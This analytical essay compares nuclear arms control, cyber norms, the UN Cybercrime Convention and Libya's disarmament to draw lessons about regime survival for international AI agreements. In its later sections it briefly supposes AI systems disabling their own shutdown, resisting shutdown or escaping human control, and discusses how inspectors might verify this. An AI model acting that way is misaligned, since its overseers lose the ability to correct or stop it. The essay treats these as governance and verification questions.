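China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. On 31 July its government called the treaty a fraud that protected the nuclear monopoly of three powers, and proposed that every country destroy its nuclear weapons. China had none, so it would have given up nothing under its own proposal. In 1959 the Soviet Union had withdrawn a promise to give China a sample bomb, and China could no longer count on Soviet protection. The two governments argued for months, and the Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) answered a Chinese statement of 1 September.

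China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, above ground, and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. National survival explains these choices best. A bomb would deter both superpowers, and China gave up little by making the promise, because a small arsenal would have been little use for a first strike. Deterrence also helped the regime, since a foreign attack was one of the likelier ways for it to fall. Once Mao had the bomb, he could have acted on his talk of surviving a nuclear war, but he built few weapons and kept the promise.

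### From accident rules to the Geneva statement

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for nuclear accidents. Each promised to guard against unauthorised use, to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and to give notice of missile tests aimed in the other's direction. They agreed on what to report eight years after setting up their hotline, so the AI incident channel of 2026, which still has no such list, is not yet late by comparison.

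The 1971 rules required each government to admit some embarrassing facts, but not to give up any weapons. Even a ruler who cared only about himself would have agreed to them, since a misunderstanding could have killed him too.

The agreement of 22 June 1973 on preventing nuclear war sounded more ambitious. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev promised to avoid threats of force that might endanger peace, and to consult urgently if nuclear war seemed possible. They made exceptions for self-defence and obligations to allies. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that Brezhnev had first wanted the two countries to renounce nuclear weapons against each other, which would have left NATO and China exposed. Washington weakened the text out of concern for allies and the balance of power, which limited what the two leaders would do for everyone's safety.

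The agreement did not stop them from using nuclear forces to send messages. That October, Brezhnev warned that he might send troops to the war between Israel and its neighbours, and the United States put its forces around the world on higher alert.

In Geneva on 21 November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said that neither side would seek military superiority. The declaration alone does not show that they meant it, but Reagan's diary is evidence that he did. In 1983 he wrote that a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas had left him greatly depressed. Even so, he refused to give up his plan for a missile defence, which Gorbachev thought would give the United States military superiority.

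The two leaders did more in 1987, when they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let inspectors watch. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, so his motives were mixed. But his government had resisted inspectors for decades, so accepting them was a sacrifice. That sacrifice is much better evidence of concern about nuclear war than Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons.

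Gorbachev's regime had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it fell in 1991. The men who tried to overthrow him that August cut him off from his nuclear command briefcase, but they did not threaten to use the weapons to save Communist rule. This is only slightly reassuring, because nuclear weapons were useless against the crowds in Moscow.

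## Cybersecurity talks and the meaning of a threat

Governments negotiating over computer security have disagreed since the late 1990s about what counts as an attack, whereas American and Soviet arms negotiators agreed on what a nuclear weapon was. The United States and most European governments use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting networks, devices and data from people who break into or disable them. Russia, China and their partners prefer "information security", which also covers the effect of information on the people who read it.

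Suppose hackers break into a ministry's server, copy genuine documents about corruption and publish them. The break-in is a security incident under both "cybersecurity" and "information security". Under "information security", the publication can be one too, even if a journalist obtained the documents without hacking. This broader term can therefore cover a danger to regime survival even when no computer is damaged.

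McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, traces the concept to the generals who ran Russia's electronic intelligence agency in the 1990s. In 1999 Russia sent the United Nations a list of threats that included the use of information to undermine other states' political, economic and social systems. Vladimir Putin signed a national doctrine on information security in 2000. Its aims included preventing illegal psychological influence on "the mass consciousness of society", according to an article by Alexander Seger in the online law journal Just Security.

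### Six threats in a regional agreement

On 16 June 2009 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, then the six members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, signed a treaty on the subject. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* lists six threats:

1. Information weapons and information warfare.
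2. Information terrorism.
3. Cybercrime.
4. The use of a dominant position in the information space to harm other states.
5. Information that harms other states' political, social and economic systems, or their "spiritual, moral and cultural environment".
6. Natural and man-made dangers to information infrastructure.

In an annex, the six governments called information weapons the main threat, because an attack could disable a country's air and missile defences and leave it unable to defend itself. American officials share this concern about national survival.

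The fifth threat is the one Western governments would not accept. According to the annex, it can come from states, organisations or individuals, and it includes "distorting the picture of the political and social system of a state". The agreement does not specify who decides whether a picture is distorted, so a government that had rigged an election could presumably call an accurate report of the count a distortion.

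The fourth threat was a complaint about rich countries keeping technology from poorer ones. In 2026 the Chinese security minister Chen Yixin repeated both complaints when he listed political rumours and foreign technology controls among the dangers from AI.

The six governments did accept one limit, a promise not to attack one another's information resources. But they provided for no inspections, and each could withhold any information whose disclosure might harm its national interests. They gave up little by making the promise because they were already partners, and help against unwelcome content was useful to all of them.

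In a statement on information technology, the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (2006) also warned that its misuse could cause "world catastrophes" as destructive as weapons of mass destruction. Twenty years ago, some of the governments that now warn about AI and humanity were already combining fear of a worldwide disaster with fear of harmful content.

### Two draft codes of conduct

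China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan took the idea to the United Nations in 2011. Under their draft code, reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011* (2011), governments would voluntarily pledge not to use information technology for hostile acts or to spread information weapons. They would also help curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' "political, economic and social stability".

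The draft protected people's right to seek and share information "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations". A government could therefore censor any information without violating the clause by first passing a law against it.

In January 2015 all six members of the regional organisation submitted a revised code to the General Assembly (United Nations, *Letter dated 9 January 2015*, 2015). They replaced the reference to national law with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but, as McKune points out, they quoted mainly the part of the covenant that lists grounds for restricting expression and left out privacy.

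They also rewrote the clause on stability. The 2011 draft asked governments to help suppress destabilising information, whoever produced it. The 2015 draft asked governments not to use information technology to undermine another country's stability. This was a real concession, because the new clause restrained states rather than their critics. However, the revised code still called for curbs on extremist and separatist content.

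McKune concludes that the sponsors wanted international approval for their controls at home, and the omission of privacy supports her conclusion. But the sponsors also had reason to fear for their national security. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had revealed the extent of American surveillance, which made complaints about one country's dominance more persuasive well beyond Russia and China. The General Assembly adopted neither draft.

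### Eleven norms without a rule on content

Meanwhile, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, were negotiating a different text. In June 2015 they agreed on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour, set out in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Only three tell governments what not to do:

- They should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts with information technology.
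- They should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its operation.
- They should not harm another country's emergency response teams, the technicians who deal with cyberattacks, or use their own teams to carry out attacks.

Under most of the other norms, governments should cooperate, share information or protect their own systems. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States got the norms on infrastructure that it wanted. Russia and China got a statement that sovereignty applies to what states do with information technology and to the equipment on their territory. The norms include respect for privacy and freedom of expression, but none calls for suppressing harmful content. The experts reached agreement by leaving out the disputed subject, and they merely "noted" the code of conduct.

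The experts also left much of the wording vague. The norms are voluntary, and the one on infrastructure covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". The experts put no limit on spying, and they did not list which systems are critical but suggested that each government give its own view.

A larger group tried to go further in June 2017 and failed. Cuba rejected the proposed text, and Russia and China reportedly did too, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized*. The dispute was about whether to state explicitly that a victim may take countermeasures and that the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply. Cuba argued that this would legitimise turning cyberspace into a battlefield. In *Explanation of Position*, the American negotiator, Markoff (2017), suggested that the objectors wanted to pursue their political ends without constraint.

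The three disputed points concerned whether a state could hit back, not censorship or dissent. That question mattered most to countries that expected to face the United States in a conflict. The talks' failure is therefore better evidence of concern for national security than for regime survival, even though several of the governments involved also censor their citizens.

### Keeping the norm on infrastructure

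On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all countries to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service over that attack and NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017. Russia denies involvement. If the charges are right, one of the governments that had negotiated the norm broke it within six months.

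The norm forbids damage but not preparation for damage, which leaves a wider gap than its legal qualifications suggest. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, transport and water companies in order to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States was placing code in Russia's power grid for a similar purpose. None of this clearly violates the 2015 text, though a hidden program that can turn off a city's water is frightening even before anyone uses it.

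Washington's own conduct has also become harder to defend. In January 2026, President Trump said that American "expertise" had turned off most of the lights in Caracas during the raid that captured Venezuela's president. In July, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) that the taboo on cyber warfare "has been openly broken", without naming a culprit. It said no country should sabotage another's energy, transport, water or financial systems. Like the norm, its statement does not mention hackers who break into such systems and wait without disrupting them.

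Some governments have used the norms' voluntary status as an excuse. In March 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Russia and Iran claimed that states could not be held accountable for such conduct until they adopted a binding treaty. That position would let both governments ignore the existing norms while demanding a stricter agreement.

It is hard to know whether the norm has restrained anyone, because nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. One mildly encouraging episode began in May 2021, when a criminal gang apparently based in Russia forced the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The next month President Biden gave Putin a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure that the United States considered off limits, and in January 2022 Russia arrested members of another gang at Washington's request. This specific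 request produced some action, but only while Moscow wanted something from Washington, and cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks after the arrests.

### A treaty with eleven crimes

Russia also wanted a binding treaty on online crime. The Council of Europe had already drawn one up with Russian participation, the Budapest Convention of 2001. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, 82 countries have joined it, including the United States. Russia never signed. It objected to a clause on access to data across borders, and in December 2019 it persuaded the General Assembly to begin work on a replacement.

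The Russian draft included incitement to "subversive or armed activities" and extremism-related offences. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 criticised these as far outside the proper scope of a cybercrime treaty. China wanted to make spreading false information a crime, as The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes 'dissemination of false information'* reported. Iran and India also sought speech offences, according to another article in Just Security. India holds competitive elections, so support for such rules extended beyond dictatorships.

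A coalition of mostly democracies refused. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024, defines eleven offences, including illegal access to computers, online fraud and child sexual abuse. Negotiators also rejected Iran's attempts, supported by Russia, to remove human rights safeguards. This account comes from Seger, who had a stake in the outcome because he used to run the secretariat of the Budapest Convention's committee, but the final text supports it.

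The two sides disagreed over the treaty's name. Russia had called its 2016 draft a convention on "combating cybercrime" but later objected to the word "cybercrime". The compromise title has 33 words and mentions both cybercrime and "information and communications technology systems". In July 2024 the Russian delegation (2024) described the treaty as the first "on information security". A few days later, in its *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegation complained that the draft left out terrorist and extremist crimes, which it considered the most dangerous.

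The UN Cybercrime Convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 parties had signed and three had ratified by 4 December 2026. The United States has not signed. The treaty will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so it has no legal force yet, and nobody can say how governments will use it.

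The three that have ratified are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that all three rejected the clause that lets another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Other governments therefore could not use that clause to sue one of them for abusing the treaty.

### Evidence against a critic

Human rights groups worry more about the rules on evidence than about the eleven crimes. Human Rights Watch, quoted by the technology blog Techdirt (2025), objects that governments will have to collect and share electronic evidence for any "serious crime", meaning any offence that carries at least four years in prison under national law. Many governments punish criticism, peaceful protest, same-sex relationships or investigative journalism that severely. In Thailand, which has signed, insulting the king is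 punishable by up to fifteen years in prison.

Each party to the treaty must also be able to intercept internet traffic in real time, according to Meduza. A government could therefore expand its surveillance capabilities and call this an international duty. In *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention*, Fidler (2025) argues that the treaty resembles the Budapest Convention in substance and that its different procedures may matter most.

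Burrows (2025), a former senior member of the American delegation, replies in *In Defense of the UN Cybercrime Convention* that the full range of cooperation applies only to the eleven offences. For other serious crimes, the treaty covers only electronic evidence, such as messages stored abroad that prosecutors may need in a murder case. He adds that the Budapest Convention allows countries to share such evidence for any criminal offence, serious or not.

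A government only has to help if the conduct is a crime in both countries. Even then, it can refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. The treaty also forbids parties from using it to suppress freedom of expression.

These protections depend on the government that receives the request. A German court could refuse to hand over a Thai exile's emails. But suppose Vietnam asked China for the emails of a writer accused of propaganda against the state. Both countries punish such writing, so the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both would not protect the writer, and China would not want to refuse.

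The treaty may not make that writer's position much worse, since China and Vietnam can already share evidence if they wish. It probably matters more for requests to countries that have few existing agreements and whose officials lack the time or independence to examine each case. Those officials might treat a request under a United Nations treaty as routine.

Burrows concedes that no treaty can guarantee good behaviour, and he relies on the member governments' regular conference to criticise abuse. But Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on how outside groups may take part in that conference, and that some governments want to restrict references to particular countries' situations. If those governments succeed, a human rights group could attend and still be unable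 to discuss an arrest in Thailand.

### The argument reaches AI

The democracies agreed to keep negotiating in exchange for a narrow list of crimes. When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it also ordered talks on a protocol that could add further offences, and AI has already come up in those talks.

In August 2026 China proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Anjum and Abdalla report that China also suggested that companies providing advertising, technical support or payments could be liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI along with extremism, public disorder and content about history. It would also preserve penalties for other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm.

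The European Union wants any new offence to be narrow and specific to computers. Britain wants governments to first determine whether existing law leaves a gap. The United States questioned whether talks should proceed before the convention is in force, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. Governments will discuss the matter again in January 2027.

China's proposal is what we would expect from a government that fears dissent spread by AI and wants other countries to treat such dissent as a common danger. It concerns people who use AI to deceive, not systems that escape human control. But regime survival is probably not the only motive, since China also proposed offences for extortion and online gambling. The proposal's definition of "false" would be better evidence of China's motives, particularly whether it covers political rumours as well as fraud.

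Russian negotiators have accused Western delegations of "hiding behind human rights slogans" to preserve their domination of the information space, according to TASS. The accusation is self-serving, but European governments do restrict online speech. In 2003 the Council of Europe added a protocol on racist material and genocide denial to the Budapest Convention. Democracies also disagree with each other about content. The United States stayed out of the protocol because of its constitutional protection of speech.

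### How far the comparison holds

AI negotiators face the same temptation to agree on a term and leave its meaning for later. An engineer and a censor can both fear "loss of control" but mean different things by it. The convention kept political speech off its list of crimes by defining particular acts. An AI agreement could likewise specify what a system does, such as disabling its own shutdown, and leave out its effects on "social stability".

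Governments agreed to the norm against damaging infrastructure but kept preparing to cause such damage. They could similarly promise to keep AI under control while continuing to train the systems most likely to escape. The details of an agreement therefore matter, even for modest measures such as the 2026 AI incident channel.

Governments have a much stronger selfish reason to prevent losing control of AI than to stop hacking. Cyberattacks are useful to the states that launch them, so no major power wants to give up the ability to hack, but no state gains from losing control of its own AI. Governments may therefore find it easier to keep a promise to report or contain such an accident than a promise not to hack.

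Hacking is also much easier to hide than training the largest AI models. A state can run a hacking unit from an ordinary office building and blame criminals for its work, while training those models takes big data centres.

The most important difference between cyberattacks and AI risk may be the harm a broken promise can do. After a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. A voluntary norm that governments sometimes break can still be worthwhile if countries recover from each violation. It would give much less protection against an AI system that nobody could shut down.

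## Libya, North Korea and disarmament as a danger to the ruler

On 19 December 2003, in a joint statement with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government renounced its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. It also promised to give up missiles with a range above 300 kilometres and to let international inspectors verify the dismantling, as Kile reports in *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological*. Foreign governments lifted most of their remaining sanctions the next year.

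In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, who had ruled since 1969. On 17 March the United Nations Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and two days later American, British and French forces began attacking his troops, some of whom had reached the edge of Benghazi, the rebels' main city. Rebels took the capital in August, and on 20 October they caught and killed him. His regime was gone, but the Libyan state survived, badly damaged. It kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations, though it later split between rival governments.

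### What North Korean officials said

On 22 March 2011, three days into the bombing, a North Korean foreign ministry official said Libya's disarmament had been a trap. The official accused Washington of coaxing Libya to disarm with "such sweet words as 'guarantee of security'", according to the English text in Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*. In a news report quoted by National Review (2011), the same official called the bargain "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". After North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013, its news agency again cited the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their nuclear programmes halfway, according to Transcend Media Service's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*.

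The attack on Libya cannot explain why North Korea wanted the bomb, because North Korea had already tested two. In East Asia Forum's *What explains nuclear choices in East Asia* (2017), the political scientist Etel Solingen writes that North Korea's rulers had sought nuclear weapons since the 1950s. She argues that the Kim family saw them as a guarantee against uprisings like those in Eastern Europe, and used them to justify the population's hardships. On her account, the attacks on Iraq and Libya "conveniently reinforced the Kims' narrative". The 2011 statement also gave North Korean diplomats a ready answer to American demands for disarmament, so it is weak evidence of what the leadership privately believed.

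North Korea's conduct since then is better evidence. In 2018, when American officials cited Libya as a model for disarming North Korea, the North Korean government reacted so angrily that President Trump briefly cancelled his summit with Kim Jong Un. In 2022 North Korea passed a law requiring its forces to launch nuclear weapons "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers their command system. Such a law is most useful to a ruler who fears that a foreign power will try to kill him first.

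### What Gaddafi gave up

Inspectors from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, found that Libya had secretly worked on converting and enriching uranium for more than 20 years. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges for enriching uranium and obtained designs for a nuclear weapon, according to Business Recorder's *Libya secretly made bomb grade plutonium* (2004).

Libya owned a design and had ordered equipment, but this did not bring it close to a bomb. Its technicians never got beyond small test groups of centrifuges. A British official said in December 2003 that Libya had been close to developing a bomb, but diplomats described the agency's view as "nowhere near", according to OODA Loop's *Libya Never Got Nuclear Plans Off Ground* (2004). Gaddafi claimed in July 2009 that he had been close, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011). The agency's judgement is the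 most credible of the three, because its inspectors had seen the equipment, while British and American officials had a diplomatic success to advertise and Gaddafi by then had reason to exaggerate what he had given up.

Gaddafi traded a failing nuclear programme for an end to sanctions, which his advisers told him would revive the oil industry. According to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, the Libyan government also wanted a strong commitment to the regime's survival. It asked for a security guarantee and did not get one, though the negotiators signalled that they would sell it military equipment. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* reports that by late 2004 Libyan officials were frustrated that neither the assurances nor the weapons had arrived.

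### Whether a bomb would have saved him

Foreign air power probably decided the war, since Gaddafi's forces were winning when the bombing began. A nuclear weapon could have saved him only by deterring those air attacks. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, thinks other countries would have been much more reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed Libya. That seems right, since nobody could have been sure that a cornered Gaddafi would not fire a nuclear weapon at Italy.

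Gaddafi could not have used a nuclear weapon on Benghazi without destroying part of his own country, and the weapon would not have stopped his soldiers from deserting. Even without foreign bombing, he might have faced a long civil war instead of winning quickly. Foreign governments might also have sent troops to seize an unsecured bomb. The roughly 11 tonnes of mustard agent that Libya still had awaiting destruction in 2011 did not deter anyone.

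The larger problem for the North Korean argument is that Gaddafi would first have had to build the bomb. If he had refused the deal in 2003, he would have had just over seven years before the 2011 uprising to make a failing programme work, under sanctions and with Western spies already inside his supply network. Israel bombed an unfinished Syrian reactor in 2007. Braut-Hegghammer also argues that personal dictators in weak states are less likely to succeed because they lack the institutions to manage such a project.

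The North Korean officials were right that the disarmament deal did not protect Gaddafi, and probably right that a working bomb would have helped him. But they were wrong to imply that he had one to give up. Their lesson applies best to a ruler who already has nuclear weapons, as theirs did.

### Insurance and exposure

A nuclear weapon can protect a ruler against foreigners who want to remove him. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that this protection appeals most to a dictator who personally controls the state. He needs to defend himself against foreign threats, but a competent army could overthrow him. Saddam Hussein so feared a coup that he restricted communication even between his senior officers. A nuclear programme puts military power in the hands of scientists, who are much less likely than generals to attempt a coup.

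Inspectors can endanger a ruler even if he has no weapons left for them to find. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about American punishment for keeping inspectors out. Iraq and Iran had fought for eight years, so this was a fear for the nation as well as the regime.

Saddam also feared for his own safety. The security services that hid Iraq's weapons programmes were the ones that guarded him, so anyone who investigated the hiding places learned about his protection. American and British aircraft bombed some of the services' buildings, and a few weeks later, in early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on them. A ruler who complied fully with such inspections would be showing his enemies how he was guarded.

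### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who expects to lose power, and perhaps his life, has little more to lose from a disastrous failure. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied this idea to war in a 1994 article, calling it "gambling for resurrection". Economists use the phrase for managers of failing banks who make very risky loans because other people will bear the extra losses.

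Hein Goemans developed the idea in *War and Punishment* (2000), a study of how the First World War ended. A democratic leader who loses a war usually loses only their office, and a very repressive dictator can suppress the discontent after a moderate defeat. Goemans argued that leaders of regimes between these two types, such as Germany's, had the most reason to keep fighting, because even a moderate defeat could bring exile, prison or death.

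Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler facing a revolt values staying in power at 100 and losing it at 0, because he expects the rebels to kill him. Negotiating gives him a 10% chance of staying in power. Putting untested AI in command of his army gives him a 25% chance of staying, a 55% chance of falling anyway, and a 20% chance of a disaster that kills him and much of the population. Negotiating is worth 10 to him and the gamble is worth 25, so he gambles. A ruler with a 90% chance of staying in power without the gamble would refuse it.

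An offer of safe exile can change the ruler's decision. If foreign governments offered the first ruler an exile that he valued at 20, but only if he negotiated, negotiating would be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20, or 28, and he would accept. In June 2011 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Gaddafi's arrest, which made any offer of exile harder to believe. He fought on until his death, which fits the theory, though stubbornness could also explain it.

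A ruler who signs an AI agreement when he is secure may face a revolt ten years later. He would then have a much stronger motive to break the agreement, and other governments would have little left to threaten him with.

### Which regimes want the bomb

The most systematic evidence about personal dictators comes from Way and Weeks, whose 2012 draft reports the tests in detail. They covered 1946 to 2009 and measured personal rule up to 1999 with eight questions, such as whether the leader controlled the security forces himself. Using two lists of nuclear weapons programmes, they found that personal dictatorships were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years on one list and 7% on the other, compared with 2.7% and 2.1% for all other regimes.

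The difference remained when Way and Weeks accounted for a country's number of land borders, military and industrial resources, and income, and when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya from the data. The difference might still have arisen because inefficient dictators spend decades on programmes that never finish, so they also looked only at when countries started. In one version of this test, personal dictatorships were about two and a half times as likely as other regimes to begin a programme in a given year. This result is less certain because the lists contain only 15 and 17 starts.

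The study is good evidence that personal dictators pursue nuclear weapons more often, but it does not measure their reasons. Way and Weeks also mention vanity and the lack of anyone who can say no to the dictator. Another explanation comes from a study described on Arms Control Wonk (2015), which found that leaders who had taken part in a rebellion were five times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons as similar leaders who had not. Many personal dictators came to power by force, so the two studies may partly describe the same people.

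Regime survival can also be a reason to stay disarmed. In her book *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Solingen compared how leaders in nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East kept power at home. She argues there, and again in *Author's Response*, that leaders who relied on exports, foreign capital and growth avoided nuclear weapons because sanctions and isolation would have ruined them. Leaders who relied on self-sufficiency and nationalism had less to lose abroad and could use a weapons programme to win support.

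Solingen's critics pointed out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had American protection. She replied that alliances mattered but did not explain enough, since North Korea sought the bomb while it had Soviet and Chinese protection. She also noted that Taiwan yielded to American pressure that other governments resisted. Nine cases are too few to settle the question, and she does not claim that domestic politics explains all of them. For Japan, she thinks several causes would each have led to the same result.

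Libya fits her argument better than it fits the view that Gaddafi was simply tricked into disarming. The Center for American Progress reports that Libya's planning minister wanted $35 billion of investment between 2001 and 2005, much of it from abroad. Gaddafi apparently judged that isolation had become more dangerous to his rule than disarmament. He may have been right at the time, because nobody in 2003 foresaw the revolts of 2011.

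### Why governments that torture sign a treaty against it

Dictatorships also join treaties that seem to forbid what keeps them in power. Researchers had noticed that dictatorships that tortured more were more likely to join the United Nations Convention against Torture, which has been in force since 1987. In *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), Vreeland set out to explain why.

Using data on dictatorships from 1985 to 1996, he found that those with several legal parties tortured more than those with one party or none, yet were more than twice as likely to sign the convention in a given year. He argues that people in the most closed dictatorships are too frightened to resist, so the police have less reason to torture them. Where a dictator permits some opposition, more people go further than he allows and are tortured, but the legal parties can also press him for concessions,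 and signing the convention is a small one.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, doubt that opposition parties would ask for a treaty that changes nothing. They argue that signing puts a ruler who tortures at risk of prosecution abroad if he is ousted. A dictator who signs and keeps torturing therefore shows his opponents that he does not expect to lose power, and they give up more easily.

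Hollyer and Rosendorff tested a prediction of this theory on 129 authoritarian leaders between 1985 and 1996. At any given time, leaders who had signed the convention were about half as likely to lose office as similar leaders who had not. Hollyer and Rosendorff say this does not prove that signing kept anyone in power, since tougher rulers may have been more likely to sign. They add that a signatory has reason to cling to office because he could be punished after leaving it. Augusto Pinochet ratified the convention as Chile's dictator in 1988, and British police arrested him under a Spanish warrant ten years later.

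Vreeland's figures on monitoring are the most useful for judging AI agreements. Of 122 dictatorships, 46 signed the Convention against Torture and 38 ratified it, but only five accepted both of the optional articles that let an expert committee hear complaints from other governments and from individuals. China ratified it in 1988 but refused to recognise the committee's power to investigate systematic torture on its own initiative.

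Autocrats do accept outside judges in some fields. *Cooperative Autocracies* (Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2018) found that bilateral investment treaties, which let a foreign company sue a government before an international tribunal for seizing its property, helped leaders stay in office, especially autocrats. Investors already expect most democracies to respect property, so a treaty reassures them most about a dictatorship. The investment that follows supports growth and can enrich the insiders whose loyalty a dictator needs, as selectorate theory would predict.

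A regime's willingness to accept outsiders seems to depend heavily on what they will see. An investment treaty restricts what a ruler can seize, and its tribunals can order compensation, but it endangers him much less than a committee that hears from torture victims, because the tribunals examine his dealings with a mining company rather than the conduct of his secret police.

### Inspecting data centres and models

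China's leaders would still have nuclear weapons if they limited AI, so they would not be in Gaddafi's position. A cap on training more capable models would also let their police keep the cameras and censorship systems they already use. The cap should therefore frighten them less than the inspections needed to enforce it, unless they expect AI to make their nuclear weapons useless.

Inspectors could count the advanced chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use without learning what anyone had typed into a chatbot. But checking whether a model resists shutdown might require access to the model itself, and a foreign inspector with that access could also find out which political questions its developers had trained it to avoid. If the police rented computers in the same building, the inspector might learn whom they were watching.

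In a 2025 report on verifying AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six approaches. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including programmes for whistleblowers. The researchers intended these methods to protect confidential information, but warned that much of the technology did not yet exist. A whistleblower programme might worry the Chinese Communist Party most, because it would require the Party to protect citizens who reported secrets to foreigners, an act Chinese law treats as espionage.

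Chips that report on their own use raise a different fear. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American legislators proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. If a foreign government could also switch the chips off, it could disable a ruler's police systems during an uprising. It could also disable hospitals and banks, so a government that cared only about the nation would object too. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave its regulators a commercial reason to complain.

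Negotiators could exempt police and military computers from inspection. This would make the agreement easier to sign for a frightened regime and for the United States, which also has intelligence agencies and company secrets to protect. But a government could then train a forbidden model inside an exempt building. A compromise might let inspectors measure the total computing power in such buildings without learning what it is used for, and forbid any one site from having enough to train the largest models.

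Access to advanced chips and foreign customers could also make an AI agreement attractive to a regime that depends on growth, much as investment treaties attract such regimes now. The Libyan case suggests that these rewards should arrive on time and continue for as long as the regime complies. A guarantee of the regime's survival would be harder to offer, because no democracy could credibly promise to stand aside while a ruler massacred his own people, and many of its voters would object if it did.

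The details of a refusal would help reveal its motive. If China accepted foreign checks on chip numbers and large training runs but refused any examination of how its models answer political questions, a likely explanation would be fear of exposing the regime's methods. If it also refused the chip counts, even with police systems exempt, concern about a rival's advantage or military secrets would become more plausible.
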